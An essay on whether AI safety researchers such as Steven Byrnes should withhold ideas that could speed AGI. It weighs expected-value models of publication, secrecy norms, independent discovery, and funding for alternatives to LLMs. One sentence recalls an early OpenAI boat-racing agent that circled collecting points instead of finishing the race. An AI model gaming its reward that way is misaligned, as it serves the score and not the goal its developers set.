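Some statements don't mention any area or ingredient, so they appear to belong at the bottom of the scale. For example, Byrnes estimates that a better algorithm could reach human level with a thousandth of the computation used to train LLMs in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so a thousandth of that would be about $2 \times 10^{22}$. He adds that the work would be easy to divide among chips and that training might take a couple of weeks.

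A developer who believed this could discard every direction that needs a data centre. If that left 16 of the 64, the estimate would provide two bits of information, and the expected number of tries would fall to 8.5. This shortens the search much more than the bare conclusion does, even though Byrnes has revealed nothing about how the algorithm works.

The estimate also affects how many people can join the search. A commenter on the same post put the computation in a human lifetime at very roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and estimated that this much computing cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost around $30,000 five years later. At the 2025 price, Byrnes's figure comes to about $13,000, which many university groups could afford. If ten groups shared the list of 64 and each tried one direction at a time, they would need fewer than four rounds on average. A lone developer who knew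 the area would need 4.5 rounds. But the commenter had reached a similar conclusion about affordability without Byrnes's theory, so well-informed readers may not have learned very much from Byrnes's estimate.

A researcher's choice of subject is another hint. Ovadya and Whittlestone treat the choice of what to study as separate from the choice of what to release. Release rules can do little about the first choice, because a researcher who leaves a section out of a paper can still hardly hide what the paper is about. In *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety*, Byrnes says he has studied the subject since 2019, and lists chapters on learning from scratch, on two kinds of predictor in the brain, and on motivation and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trusted his judgment could work out roughly where to look from the chapter titles.

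In a talk published as *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*, he justified his choice of subject by saying that researchers should prepare for any plausible path to AGI, and called this a polite, diplomatic "cop out". If that were his only reason, we could infer little about his beliefs from his subject, because somebody ought to be studying each path. But he went on to say that he thought brain-like AGI was very likely, and that he wouldn't argue for this in the talk.

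A refusal to explain can also be informative. The search example assumes that the developer knows the answer is on the list. Suppose instead that the developer thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that it is. The first direction tried then has a 1 in 256 chance of success. If a respected researcher's refusal convinces the developer that somebody has found something, and raises the one-in-four chance to one in two, the first try has a 1 in 128 chance. Striking half the directions off the list would improve the odds by the same amount, though the refusal hasn't ruled out any of them. Bostrom describes this kind of effect when he warns that concealment can advertise an idea.

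The effect of Byrnes's own refusals is probably much smaller than that. The human brain already shows that some algorithm works, and he has said that nobody understands the cortex, so his silence is weak evidence that he has the answer. But he refuses to discuss only some topics, and readers may be able to infer from this where the sensitive material is. One sympathetic reader doubted that brain-like learning would turn out to be vastly more efficient than LLMs or that researchers would work it out all at once. Instead of asking for Byrnes's reasons, the reader told him that they were presumably an infohazard. That reader had guessed, correctly or not, that the secret concerned efficiency.

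Formal procedures can have the same weakness. Under Navaie's proposal, a committee that restricts research has to publish a log entry with the disclosure level, a date for reconsidering the decision and the categories of material withheld. He argues that this lets outsiders audit the restriction without defeating it. That is plausible for model weights or a dataset, but the category for an idea could easily be the name of its area, and in the search example, knowing the area saved most of the searching.

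### What safety writing has to reveal

Byrnes can't do his job at level 1, because he has to describe a brain-like system to study how people might make it safe. In his 2022 announcement, *Intro to brain-like AGI safety series just finished*, he likened the parts of the design that matter for safety to "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning". In such a system, one component, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow. Byrnes also specified that the critic would predict several quantities at once instead of a single score.

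Model-based reinforcement learning is a very large family of methods. Byrnes has guessed that researchers have published 500 kinds, all different from each other and from what the brain does. A developer who read the series would know which family to look in but would still have to invent the important part.

He can be more open about some parts of the system than others. He calls the part of the brain that learns from scratch the "Learning Subsystem". It includes the cortex and makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain. He calls the part that supplies the rewards the "Steering Subsystem". Much of his safety research is about how the Steering Subsystem produces motives such as compassion, and he can discuss that in detail while leaving the cortex's learning algorithm vague.

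Safety and capabilities still overlap somewhat under this division. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes treats reverse-engineering the Steering Subsystem, at least well enough to enable brain-like AGI, as a step towards building it, so his work on that subsystem contributes to something a developer would need. It would probably help a careful developer more than a careless one, since the careless developer could use any crude reward that produced impressive results, which is the outcome Byrnes fears most.

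People outside AI safety also read this work. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the two-subsystem picture as a "remarkable synthesis" that offers new insight into how the brain trains itself. Its author had been interested since 2016 in the idea that evolution gave the brain many specific training signals. The essay is evidence that an account written for AI safety can interest people who want to understand the brain for other reasons, but it doesn't show that the account has helped anyone build anything.

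Byrnes's choice of subject therefore takes him to level 2, and his descriptions of the system take him partway to level 3. How much this gives away depends on what his readers already knew. He says that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex, and that the neuroscience entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins has a similar two-part view of the brain. If this is the right area to search, those people were already searching it. An engineer who had only considered LLMs could learn much more.

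Byrnes could in principle publish nothing about the design until somebody else discovered it, which is one of the timing options Ovadya and Whittlestone list. That makes sense when a delay gives people time to prepare defences. But Byrnes expects at most two years, and possibly no time at all, between brain-like AI still seeming irrelevant to AGI and the arrival of superintelligence. If he waited for the discovery to become public, there would be almost no time left for the safety research that his silence was supposed to allow time for.

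## The argument for withholding whether the idea is right or wrong

In a footnote to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes explained why he didn't share his ideas about LLMs. He thought it was just as well not to spread them if they were wrong, and if they were right, he still didn't want to because they could make transformative AI come marginally sooner. He acknowledged that spreading them would also have various benefits, but thought the downsides mostly outweighed these.

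The appeal of this argument is that Byrnes can act on it without knowing whether he is right. It needs four premises:

- Transformative AI is worse if it comes sooner.
- A wrong idea does no good in public.
- A right idea speeds developers up once it is public.
- The harm from that speed-up is greater than the good a right idea would do in public.

Byrnes defended the premise about timing in the body of the post, but he supported the comparison of harm and good only with the remark in parentheses.

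### The expected value of publishing

The premises correspond to terms in a formula for the expected value of publishing an idea:

$$EV = p\,(B_{\text{right}} - q\,\Delta\,h) + (1-p)\,B_{\text{wrong}}$$

- $p$ is the probability that the idea is right.
- $q$ is the probability that a right idea, once public, changes what developers do.
- $\Delta$ is how much sooner transformative AI arrives if it does.
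- $h$ is the harm from each unit of time by which it arrives sooner.
- $B_{\text{right}}$ and $B_{\text{wrong}}$ are the good that publishing does, apart from any speed-up, if the idea is right and if it is wrong.

As an illustration, suppose that $p = 0.2$, $q = 0.05$ and $\Delta = 6$ months, although Byrnes has never given such numbers. The expected acceleration is $0.2 \times 0.05 \times 6 = 0.06$ months, or about two days. That average combines a 99 per cent chance of no effect with a 1 per cent chance of losing half a year.

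Losing even two days could do great harm, depending on how much each day of delay reduces the risk. Suppose a year's delay would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point. Two days would then lower it by about 1 in 20,000, or roughly 400,000 expected lives in a population of 8 billion. Byrnes could therefore think it badly wrong to publish his ideas even if he believed they would almost certainly change nothing. But high stakes also raise the value of the benefits. Publishing would be worth the two days if it helped alignment researchers enough to lower the risk by more than 1 in 20,000 on average.

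If we measure everything in days of delay, $h = 1$ and a benefit of 3 is as much good as three days' delay would do. With 30-day months, $q\Delta$ is 9 days. If a wrong idea does neither good nor harm in public, $B_{\text{wrong}}$ is zero and the formula becomes $p\,(B_{\text{right}} - 9)$, whose sign doesn't depend on $p$. Byrnes should then publish if a right idea would do more good than nine days' delay, and not otherwise, however likely he is to be right.

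This no longer holds if publishing a wrong idea has any value. Suppose publishing is worth three days if the idea is right and half a day if it is wrong. The expected value is then $0.2 \times (3 - 9) + 0.8 \times 0.5 = -0.8$ days, so withholding is narrowly better. A large enough change to any one input would reverse this result.

| Input | Starting value | Publishing is better if the value is |
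|---|---|---|
| Probability that the idea is right ($p$) | 0.2 | below about 0.08 |
| Probability that developers respond ($q$) | 0.05 | below about 0.03 |
| Acceleration if they do ($\Delta$) | 180 days | below 100 days |
| Harm per day of acceleration ($h$) | 1 | below about 0.56 |
| Good done by a right idea ($B_{\text{right}}$) | 3 days | above 7 days |
| Good done by a wrong idea ($B_{\text{wrong}}$) | 0.5 days | above 1.5 days |

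Nobody knows any of these inputs to within a factor of three, so Byrnes can't use the formula to decide what to do. It does show what people who disagree with him must disagree about. Oddly, it also implies that a researcher who becomes less confident in a theory should become more willing to publish it.

### Whether sooner is worse

Byrnes argues for delay because he thinks very dangerous AI will come eventually, the world is nowhere near ready, and people are making slow but steady progress on getting ready. One commenter on the 2023 post questioned that progress, saying that much of the AI safety community's work seemed to have unclear value and that people who started in safety often moved into capabilities work.

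In reply, Byrnes named two recent concepts he found clarifying. One was goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal its makers didn't intend. He also thought his own series on brain-like AGI was influencing people, and he guessed that young AI researchers were less likely to mock the danger than the older ones who were retiring. He admitted a sceptic might not find this convincing. These examples are thin evidence for a rate of progress, but any progress makes $h$ positive, provided that an earlier arrival has no advantages.

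Another reader asked whether there was a good chance that unknown algorithms would have properties that help people control them. If they did, their earlier arrival might do less harm. The reader argued only that nobody should confidently expect such algorithms to be hard to control, not that they would be easier to control than LLMs. Byrnes answered that he didn't have completely unknown algorithms in mind. He expects systems that rely much more on reinforcement learning than LLMs do, and he thinks that more reinforcement learning generally makes an AI less safe.

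Byrnes noted in the 2023 post that AI researchers often see an earlier arrival as a benefit. For them $h$ is negative, so the argument gives them no reason to keep anything secret.

### What a wrong idea is worth in public

If Byrnes is wrong, publication would give other people a chance to show him why. Beren Millidge (2023), in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, argued that this chance for correction is the main thing lost to secrecy. Millidge supported keeping hazardous ideas secret when he joined the alignment community, but changed his mind after seeing how it worked in practice.

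He had often heard people call an idea a serious infohazard. When they eventually told him the idea, he recognised it as something machine-learning researchers had published years before, with mixed results. He thinks this happens because people who don't intend to pursue an idea see little point in a gruelling literature search. Even a thorough search can mislead them, since researchers find it hard to publish failures. An apparent gap in the literature may exist because several doctoral students tried the obvious approach and gave up. Claiming to hold a dangerous secret also raises a person's status, and nobody can test the claim.

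Byrnes is in a better position than the people Millidge describes, because he publishes most of his theory of the brain and gets criticism of it. But he withholds the part about LLMs, where an error could have serious consequences. A researcher who wrongly believes that LLMs will fail may spend a career preparing for a system that arrives too late to matter.

As a rough calculation, suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the researcher is wrong, a 10 per cent chance that open debate would reveal the error, and five years of misdirected work to save if it did. The expected saving is $0.8 \times 0.1 \times 5 = 0.4$ years, or 146 days of one person's work. If the alignment field had 500 equally productive people, it would lose 900 days of work to the two-day acceleration (more exactly 1.8 days). On these numbers, publication would be justified only if at least seven researchers stood to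 save this much. The more people an influential researcher persuades to plan around an undefended claim, the stronger the case for defending it in public.

Byrnes has a partial answer to this. He studies the safety of model-based reinforcement learning, and he pointed out in 2023 that such a system might closely resemble the brain or use more familiar deep neural networks, so his work could still be useful if the details of his theory were wrong. He could also show the withheld part to people he trusts. But Millidge expects groups of trusted insiders to be swamped with requests, and doubts that a small circle formed early in a field will include most of the people with something useful to say. Einstein was a patent clerk when he made his first great discoveries, and he couldn't have made them if a few elite professors had kept physics to themselves.

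Publishing a wrong idea can also do harm. Byrnes worried in 2025 about dissuading people from preparing for dangerous LLMs. If he did that with a wrong idea, $B_{\text{wrong}}$ could be negative, which would strengthen his argument.

### Whether somebody else would find it anyway

Publishing an idea can't bring AI closer by more than the time it would have taken somebody else to publish it. If ten groups working independently would each find the idea about once a decade, the first discovery would come after one year on average. With 37 such groups, it would come in just under 100 days, the point in the table where publishing becomes better. Millidge thinks capabilities research is rather like an efficient market, where so many people share and test ideas that an outsider's clever idea has usually been tried already. One commenter on the 2023 post expected the search to get even faster as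 automated systems built with LLMs searched published papers and code and tried millions of variations.

Byrnes doubts that ideas appear as soon as people look for them. His example was belief propagation, a method for updating probabilities across a network of related variables, which Judea Pearl published in 1982. Byrnes asked why nobody had published it in 1962, or in 1922. A commenter replied that it would have had little use before computers. Byrnes then pointed to the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to break a signal into its frequencies. The modern version dates from 1965, but Gauss had the basic idea in 1805, and other people had the gist of it in 1932 and 1942. Both methods would have run on a 1960s mainframe, so he couldn't see why belief propagation took so much longer.

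The story of the Fourier transform also shows that an idea can exist for a very long time without being generally available. A commenter made a similar distinction in June 2026 between a danger that experts can work out and one that is common knowledge. Publishing an idea may do little for a developer who was about to find it independently, but it can matter a great deal to the hundreds who were not looking for it.

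Another LessWrong commenter, responding to Millidge, went further, arguing that if AI needs a new paradigm, somebody has probably already proposed it and been ignored because it hasn't been shown to work or sounds implausible. A random person who repeats the idea is no danger, since random people make such claims all the time, but the same words may be dangerous from a prominent researcher giving a keynote or from somebody unusually good at explaining things. On this account, $q$ depends on the speaker, and Byrnes has more reason for caution than an anonymous commenter with the same idea, even though the idea he is withholding may already be in print.

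*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines similar questions about the deliberate misuse of AI research. It concludes that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. The best-funded laboratories may be able to discover it themselves. Smaller groups could be in the zone, especially if Byrnes is right that brain-like AGI needs little computing power.

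Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publishing has less effect if a would-be misuser would discover the result independently. But they reject the excuse that another researcher will soon publish the same result. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Suppose ten people hold the same idea and each has a 10 per cent chance of publishing it. If one of them resolves to stay silent, there is still a 61 per cent chance that at least one of the other nine will publish ($1 - 0.9^9$), so staying silent seems nearly pointless. If all ten resolve to stay silent, the idea stays private, so each person's restraint achieves much more as part of a shared rule than it does alone.

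### Lone discoverers

Millidge also objects that the culture of AI safety relies on a "great man" theory of progress, in which one genius solves the problem and nobody else matters much. He was writing mainly about alignment, which he thinks will need many people building on each other's work, as most sciences do. He thinks secrecy keeps those people out. He argues that if advances in machine learning had been shared only with the experts of 2012, almost none of the people who have contributed since would have entered the field.

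The forum user Noosphere89 relayed the essay on LessWrong in December 2023, in *The problem with infohazards as a concept*, but changed the target of its objection. Noosphere89 argued that talk of infohazards implies that an individual or a small group can discover world-ending technology, which is rarely how discovery works. This objection applies more directly to Byrnes, because his argument assumes that one person's unpublished idea could change when transformative AI arrives.

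The commenters tested the objection on two inventions from Bell Labs. The inventors of the transistor worried that a university laboratory, such as Purdue's, would beat them to it, so secrecy could have delayed the transistor only briefly. Secrecy about Claude Shannon's information theory might have caused a longer delay. Shannon showed that any communication channel has a single capacity, measured in bits, whatever kind of message it carries. One commenter argued that nobody else was close to this idea, and that most engineers assumed different kinds of information needed different equipment. Another doubted that the theory had sped up anything practical. Richard Hamming published the first efficient error-correcting code in 1950, but digital computers had only just arrived, and other engineers might have devised such a code without Shannon. The first commenter took the fact that Hamming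 had shared an office with Shannon as a sign that Shannon had influenced his work.

Both sides nearly agreed that the two cases differed because many people saw the transistor as a problem worth solving, while hardly anyone had realised that information theory was a problem. Byrnes's subject looks more like the transistor, since many people are already trying to find out how the cortex learns. But they haven't succeeded so far, which shows that having many people search doesn't guarantee a quick discovery. Byrnes could also have noticed something that others don't see as a problem.

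Millidge would allow people to call an idea an infohazard only if they had strong empirical evidence that it advances capabilities more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference; that it works on real systems at scale; that machine-learning researchers don't already know it; and that it has no particular value for safety. A theory of what LLMs lack would probably fail this test, because a theory isn't a working system, and Byrnes's ideas about how brains learn are also the basis of his safety research.

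The commenter who had written about ignored paradigms objected to the requirement that an idea work at scale. In a world with modern aircraft but no rockets, early rockets would be worse than any aeroplane, and wouldn't fly at all until somebody invented the fuel. The fuel would still be real progress, even though it wouldn't improve existing aircraft. Similarly, one piece of a theory of the brain might accomplish nothing until the others were in place.

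This is a good reason not to demand proof at scale, but it leaves someone with an idea no way to find out whether it is dangerous. Millidge also makes an exception, saying that someone who discovers a technique that speeds up training a hundredfold should generally not share it. Byrnes thinks that a better algorithm could need a thousandth of the computation. If his ideas pointed the way to such an algorithm, even Millidge might want him to be careful.

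### Shared policies

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy took a position between Byrnes's and Millidge's in *Needed: AI infohazard policy* (2020). She wanted her colleagues to debate the matter openly and agree on a policy, or at least on a reasonable range of policies. Organisations might already have rules, but as far as she knew they didn't share or coordinate them. She warned that people acting reasonably in isolation could together produce a bad result.

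Kosoy held that some results are worth publishing even if they bring AI closer, because they make a good outcome more likely. In the formula, this means $B_{\text{right}}$ can exceed $q\Delta h$. Byrnes agrees. He wrote in another footnote that the safety benefits of disclosure sometimes outweigh the harm of AI arriving earlier, and he called the topic tricky. If he disagrees with Kosoy, it is about which results qualify.

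Her list of considerations, which ArnoldIT's *Infohazards* (2020) reprinted, also distinguishes a "midgame" from an "endgame". In the midgame no group can reach safe AGI alone, so researchers should publish most results. In the endgame one group might be able to, and the incentives for secrecy grow. This distinction is hard to apply to brain-like AGI as Byrnes imagines it. The essential algorithm is still missing, which suggests the midgame, but he expects the endgame to last two years at most. A community that waited for clear signs of the endgame before turning to secrecy could easily be too late.

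A commenter urged Kosoy to involve the wider machine-learning community in writing any guidelines. She replied that she wanted guidelines for her own research and for other alignment researchers, and that the wider AI community was the group she wanted to withhold things from. Such a policy can coordinate people who share the premise that sooner is worse, but it can't stop anyone else from publishing the same idea.

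Conjecture, an alignment company where Millidge worked, has published its disclosure rules. It argued that two organisations can talk more freely if both know what they may share and with whom, but acknowledged that secrecy can hurt productivity. Millidge, writing about organisations in general, said that secrecy isolates people, deprives them of feedback and distracts them with contests over who gets to know what.

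### Why Byrnes states the conclusion

Despite the case for silence, Byrnes tells people that LLMs will fall short, partly because he wants alignment researchers to prepare for another route to AGI. In 2024 he wrote that many of them gave more than a 10 per cent chance to a future in which human researchers invent AGI without LLMs. He thought this was high enough for everyone to agree that the scenario was worth thinking through, even if they considered another one more likely.

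In the 2023 post he described a "weird disconnect" among people who work on catastrophic AI risk. When asked, some gave a probability of 50 per cent or more to designs quite unlike LLMs, but they talked and worked as if such designs would never matter. The charitable explanation was that LLMs would be the more urgent danger and the easier one to work on, and the uncharitable one was that these people didn't believe their own numbers. Either way, there would be too little research on agents that learn mainly by reinforcement, and too much that applied only to the peculiarities of chatbots.

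Byrnes also wanted people to stop associating doubts about LLMs with dismissing the danger of AI. One of his examples was Sarah Constantin's essay *Why I am not an AI doomer*. Constantin accepted that AGI is possible, that it would kill everyone by default and that preventing this would be difficult. She disputed only the claims that AGI would arrive soon and that larger LLMs would lead to it. Byrnes thought she should have chosen a different title. Someone who publicly doubts LLMs but still fears AI helps show that the two views are compatible.

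The conclusion also affects policy. In 2023 campaigners were calling for a pause in training the largest models. Byrnes thought a pause was probably good if transformative AI would be an LLM, and probably counterproductive if it would be something very different. He guessed that work on larger models competes with work on better algorithms, so pausing it would speed up the work on algorithms. In the comments he listed considerations on the other side, such as worse AI coding assistants and lower profits to reinvest in research, and said he wasn't very confident about the overall effect. Someone deciding whether to support a pause would want to know how likely LLMs are to fall short of transformative AI, even without an explanation of why.

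### Whether the same argument rules out the conclusion

The argument in Byrnes's footnote also applies to the claim that LLMs won't get there. If that claim is wrong, it is better not to spread it, and if it is right, spreading it could turn a developer towards a better approach. Someone who accepted this reasoning without weighing the benefits of disclosure would have to withhold the conclusion too. Byrnes can consistently publish the conclusion and withhold the mechanisms only if the balance of risks and benefits differs between them.

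There are good reasons to think it does. In the earlier search example, the bare conclusion saved an unbiased developer about an eighth as many tries as the full explanation did. If the acceleration shrinks in proportion, it falls from nine days to a little over one. The likely audience also matters, because doubt about LLMs was, by Byrnes's account, already mainstream among AI researchers in 2023, but it may be news to the alignment researchers he wants to reach. However, some of those alignment researchers work at companies that have invested heavily in LLMs, and whether companies change course in response is an empirical question.

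The conclusion is also at least as likely to be true as the explanation. If Byrnes's explanation is right, LLMs will fall short, but they could also fall short for a reason he hasn't thought of. Suppose the conclusion has a 50 per cent chance of being right. If it is right, it speeds developers up by 1.1 days and leads to preparation worth five days. If it is wrong, it distracts people from dangerous LLMs at a cost of three days. The expected value of publishing is

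$$0.5 \times (5 - 1.1) + 0.5 \times (-3) = 0.45 \text{ days}.$$

Publishing is better in this example, but it would be worse if the loss from distraction rose from three days to four. Misleading the people who are preparing for LLMs is a bigger danger here than helping developers. Byrnes repeatedly says that he could be wrong and that others should carry on preparing for LLMs, and these statements reduce the main harm of publishing his conclusion.

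A weaker statement would give developers even less to act on than the bare conclusion. Byrnes could say that AI unlike LLMs has at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving first, and that somebody should prepare for it. He did roughly this in 2024, when he asked readers to consider the scenario even if they didn't think it was likely. But many of the people he was addressing already accepted a probability that high and, by his account, hadn't changed their work. Accepting a 10 per cent chance also wouldn't settle whether they should support a pause, since Byrnes thinks a pause that helps in the other 90 per cent of cases would probably be worth having.

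## Whether a bare conclusion changes what AI developers do

Publishing the conclusion while withholding the mechanism only makes sense if developers can't do much with the conclusion. A developer who hears that LLMs will fall short might stop wasting effort on them, switch to a different approach, or spend less on AI altogether. The developer might also ignore the claim, having heard it many times before. That seems to be by far the most common response, but the others are possible, and some would bring transformative AI closer while others would delay it.

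### What a known dead end is worth

*The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms that hide failed research from each other. The firms compete on a risky line of research, such as a new type of drug, that has about a one-in-six chance of leading to a large prize and is otherwise a dead end. A second line offers a small but certain prize. On each line, only the first firm to succeed gets the prize. Each firm can see the other's successes, but not its failures or what it is working on.

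A firm that discovers the dead end keeps quiet and switches to the safe line, which it then has to itself for a while. Its rival carries on with research that can't succeed, though the rival's doubts do grow, because each month without news makes a hidden failure more likely. If the firm starts with confidence $\mu_0$ that the line is good, and its rival gets results at a rate of $\lambda$ per month, its confidence after $t$ months of silence is

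$$\mu_t = \frac{\mu_0}{1 + (1-\mu_0)\,\lambda t}.$$

In the drug example, the weaker firm starts with 17 per cent confidence in a line of research, and its stronger rival gets results at a rate of 6.5 per cent a month. After 36 months of silence, the weaker firm's confidence has fallen to about 6 per cent and it gives up, even though the line may be good.

Akcigit and Liu chose their figures to resemble the pharmaceutical industry. In their example, firms spend an average of 14.9 years on risky research for each successful drug, compared with 11 years if they share their failures. The cost per drug is $499 million instead of $382 million. Secrecy reduces total value by 12 to 13 per cent compared with full sharing, and nearly all of this loss comes from firms repeating research that a rival already knows is a dead end. When Akcigit and Liu cut the net return on the safe line of research to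 one dollar, firms still hid their failures in order to protect that dollar, at a total cost of $19.3 million.

These results come from a simple model and don't measure real companies' losses, but the basic idea is plausible. Akcigit and Liu also describe the Polymath Project, in which 27 mathematicians worked publicly on an unsolved problem, sharing even their wrong turns, and solved a generalised version of it in 37 days.

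If LLMs are a dead end, anyone who wants powerful AI soon should therefore be glad to learn it. Byrnes wants powerful AI later, so what Akcigit and Liu count as waste is useful delay to him. This is roughly why he was reluctant in 2025 to dissuade people rushing towards superintelligence from working on the wrong thing.

However, a bare conclusion is a poor substitute for the information in Akcigit and Liu's model. They propose a scheme in which a firm that reports a dead end receives a payment from its rival, and they assume the firm can prove the failure with its data. Without proof, a dishonest firm could collect the payment and also scare its rival away from a good line of research. Byrnes has no motive to do that, but he doesn't offer proof either.

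LLMs also differ from a failed drug in that they earn money. A company could accept Byrnes's conclusion that LLMs will never become superintelligent and still train larger ones because customers will pay for them.

Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, studied whether drug companies dropped their own projects after a competitor's project failed. He followed projects in phase II trials, usually the first major test of whether a drug works, from 1997 to 2014. On average, news of a failure made almost no difference. But companies became 23 per cent more likely to drop their own project if the competitor's drug used the same technology, and more than twice as likely if it was also aimed at the same market. Companies responded less to every kind of news when their own project was in the final stage of trials.

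These companies were reacting to the public failure of something very similar to their own product. An AI company might react the same way if a competitor spent billions on a training run and got nothing for it. Byrnes, by contrast, draws a conclusion about LLMs in general and reports no experiment, and the companies it reaches have already invested heavily in LLMs.

### Moving to another approach

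Some researchers who think LLMs aren't enough have left large companies to build something else. The news site Transformer covered several of them in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026). Yann LeCun left Meta, and his start-up, AMI Labs, works on "world models", which learn how the world behaves by observing it and can predict what an action will do. David Silver, who led reinforcement-learning research at Google DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn by trial and error without imitating people. Yuan Cao, also formerly of DeepMind, co-founded Unreasonable Labs to combine LLMs with explicit, rule-like reasoning. Some of these companies have raised large sums from investors.

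| Company | Approach | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | World models that predict the effects of actions | Over $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning without human data | Over $1 billion |
| World Labs | World models | $1 billion |
| Odyssey | World models | $310 million |
| Unreasonable Labs | LLMs with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million |

The founders attracted this money with a specific alternative and, in some cases, famous past results, rather than with a bare conclusion. Silver wrote that language, video and code were "in good hands" without him, so he wasn't predicting that LLMs would fail.

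The investors in Sutskever's company, SSI, came closest to following an unexplained claim. But they may have heard more in private, and they were backing someone who had already helped create modern AI. Byrnes also has nothing for them to invest in.

Investors also need a name for what they are buying. In March 2026 AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted that within six months every company would be calling itself a world model to raise funding. "World model" can become a fashion because people can put it in a pitch or a job advertisement, which they can't do with the bare conclusion that LLMs lack something.

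If developers left LLMs for the alternatives, it could make AI more dangerous as well as bringing it closer. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, told Transformer that a paradigm based on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous". He thinks that LLMs pick up roughly normal human values from the text they learn from, and that developers can adjust these. A system that learned only from its own rewards would have no such starting point. In OpenAI's early days, for example, researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, and it went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Byrnes has much the same worry about reinforcement learning, so he particularly wants to avoid sending developers towards it.

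### Less investment, or less worry

Doubts about LLMs could also slow AI development. Companies rely on investors to fund expensive training runs, and investors who believed LLMs would hit a limit might refuse to fund the next one. Byrnes might not welcome this, because a collapse in LLM funding, like a pause on large models, might free talented people to look for the algorithms he fears, though it might also leave them without anyone to pay them.

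Public doubt doesn't seem to have reduced investment much. LeCun, one of the world's most famous AI researchers, has criticised LLMs for years to much larger audiences than Byrnes reaches, while companies have spent more and more on them. They might have spent even more without his criticism, but if its effect is this hard to see, the effect of an undefended sentence on LessWrong must be tiny.

Complacency is a more realistic danger. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a popular argument that LLMs can never be AGI, so AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far away to worry about. He thinks the last step fails even if the rest is right.

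To estimate how long a new paradigm might take, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, something that has lasted $t$ years has a probability of $t/(t+s)$ of lasting another $s$ years. The chance that it ends within $s$ years reaches 25 per cent when

$$\frac{t}{t+s} = 0.75, \qquad s = \frac{t}{3}.$$

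The transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives a 25 per cent chance of an equally important advance within three years. Modern deep learning was 16 years old, which gives the same chance of an advance of that size within a little over five years. Even someone who is certain that LLMs will fail should therefore take seriously the possibility of AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The estimate is very rough because it relies on a single interval and ignores everything else known about AI. It also depends on which advance the interval is measured from. Alexander's list of landmarks includes letting models think for longer before they answer, which he dates to 2024. Another advance of that size would have a 25 per cent chance of arriving within eight months. A reader can't tell which figure to use without knowing how big the missing piece is. The bare conclusion doesn't include that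 information, so it is compatible with both a small adjustment to LLMs and a century of work.

One reader replied that the essay had ended a comfortable period of ignorance. The reader had been relying partly on Byrnes's claim that an imitation learner can't become a continual learner, and on the idea that nobody could predict how long it would take to overcome that limitation. Byrnes had published an argument for his claim, so it wasn't a bare conclusion, but someone who trusted his judgment could take the same comfort from the conclusion alone. He can guard against this by saying, whenever he gives his doubts about LLMs, that he thinks superintelligence is probably 5 to 25 years away, which few people would find comforting.

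### How common the claim already is

By 2026 a developer would have had trouble avoiding the claim that LLMs lack something. Four of its best-known advocates disagree about what the missing thing is:

- LeCun wants a model of the world that predicts in abstract terms. His design would discard unimportant detail instead of predicting every word or pixel.
- Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Patel in September 2025 that LLMs learn to imitate people and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions.
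- Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else, and has long argued for explicit symbols and rules.
- François Chollet wants to combine deep learning with a search over small programs, so that a system can assemble a new method when it meets a new kind of problem.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, also has doubts. In an interview quoted by Transformer, he said that existing techniques might reach AGI with some innovation, and gave a chance of about 50 per cent that one or two big ideas were still missing. If somebody convinced him that ideas were definitely missing, he would gain only about one bit of information, much less than the committed LLM developer gained in the earlier search example. Hassabis would still have to find out what the ideas were.

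The gap people name most often is probably continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. According to the forum essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026), researchers frequently name it first when asked what is missing, and it was Patel's first reason for expecting AGI later than many people at the leading companies do. The essay explains that an LLM has two kinds of memory. Its weights hold what it learned in training, and its context window holds the text it is working on. Nothing passes from the context window into the weights, so the model keeps nothing from a conversation once it ends. The essay compares this to a form of amnesia in which patients remember their old lives but can't form new memories.

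Google researchers have already published designs that address this. In December 2024 they described Titans, which adds a memory module whose weights change slightly during use to store surprising information. A later design, Hope, has parts that update at different speeds, so recent information can gradually affect the slower, more stable parts. In one experiment, the researchers gave models material on two languages with little written text, first Manchu and then Kalamang. A standard model forgot much of the Manchu when learning Kalamang, while a version with three speeds of memory did almost as well on each language as if it had learned only that one.

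These experiments were small. The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters, while GPT-3 had more than 200 times as many in 2020. Changing the weights separately for each user would also be expensive, because companies save money by running many users' requests through the same weights at once. But *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* expresses a strong suspicion that several leading companies are trying to make something like this work at scale.

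Start-ups have gone further and made the limitation part of their advertising. In November 2026 Noeri, a company founded by two Stanford professors, announced that it had raised $110 million and said in its press release that today's AI models "are frozen once training is done". Trajectory, which retrains models using feedback from the businesses that use them, raised $45 million, according to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*. Graphon Labs, which wants to give AI agents a lasting memory, raised $35 million, according to Dina (2026) in *Graphon Labs raises $35m Series A to stop AI agents forgetting*. The three rounds total $190 million.

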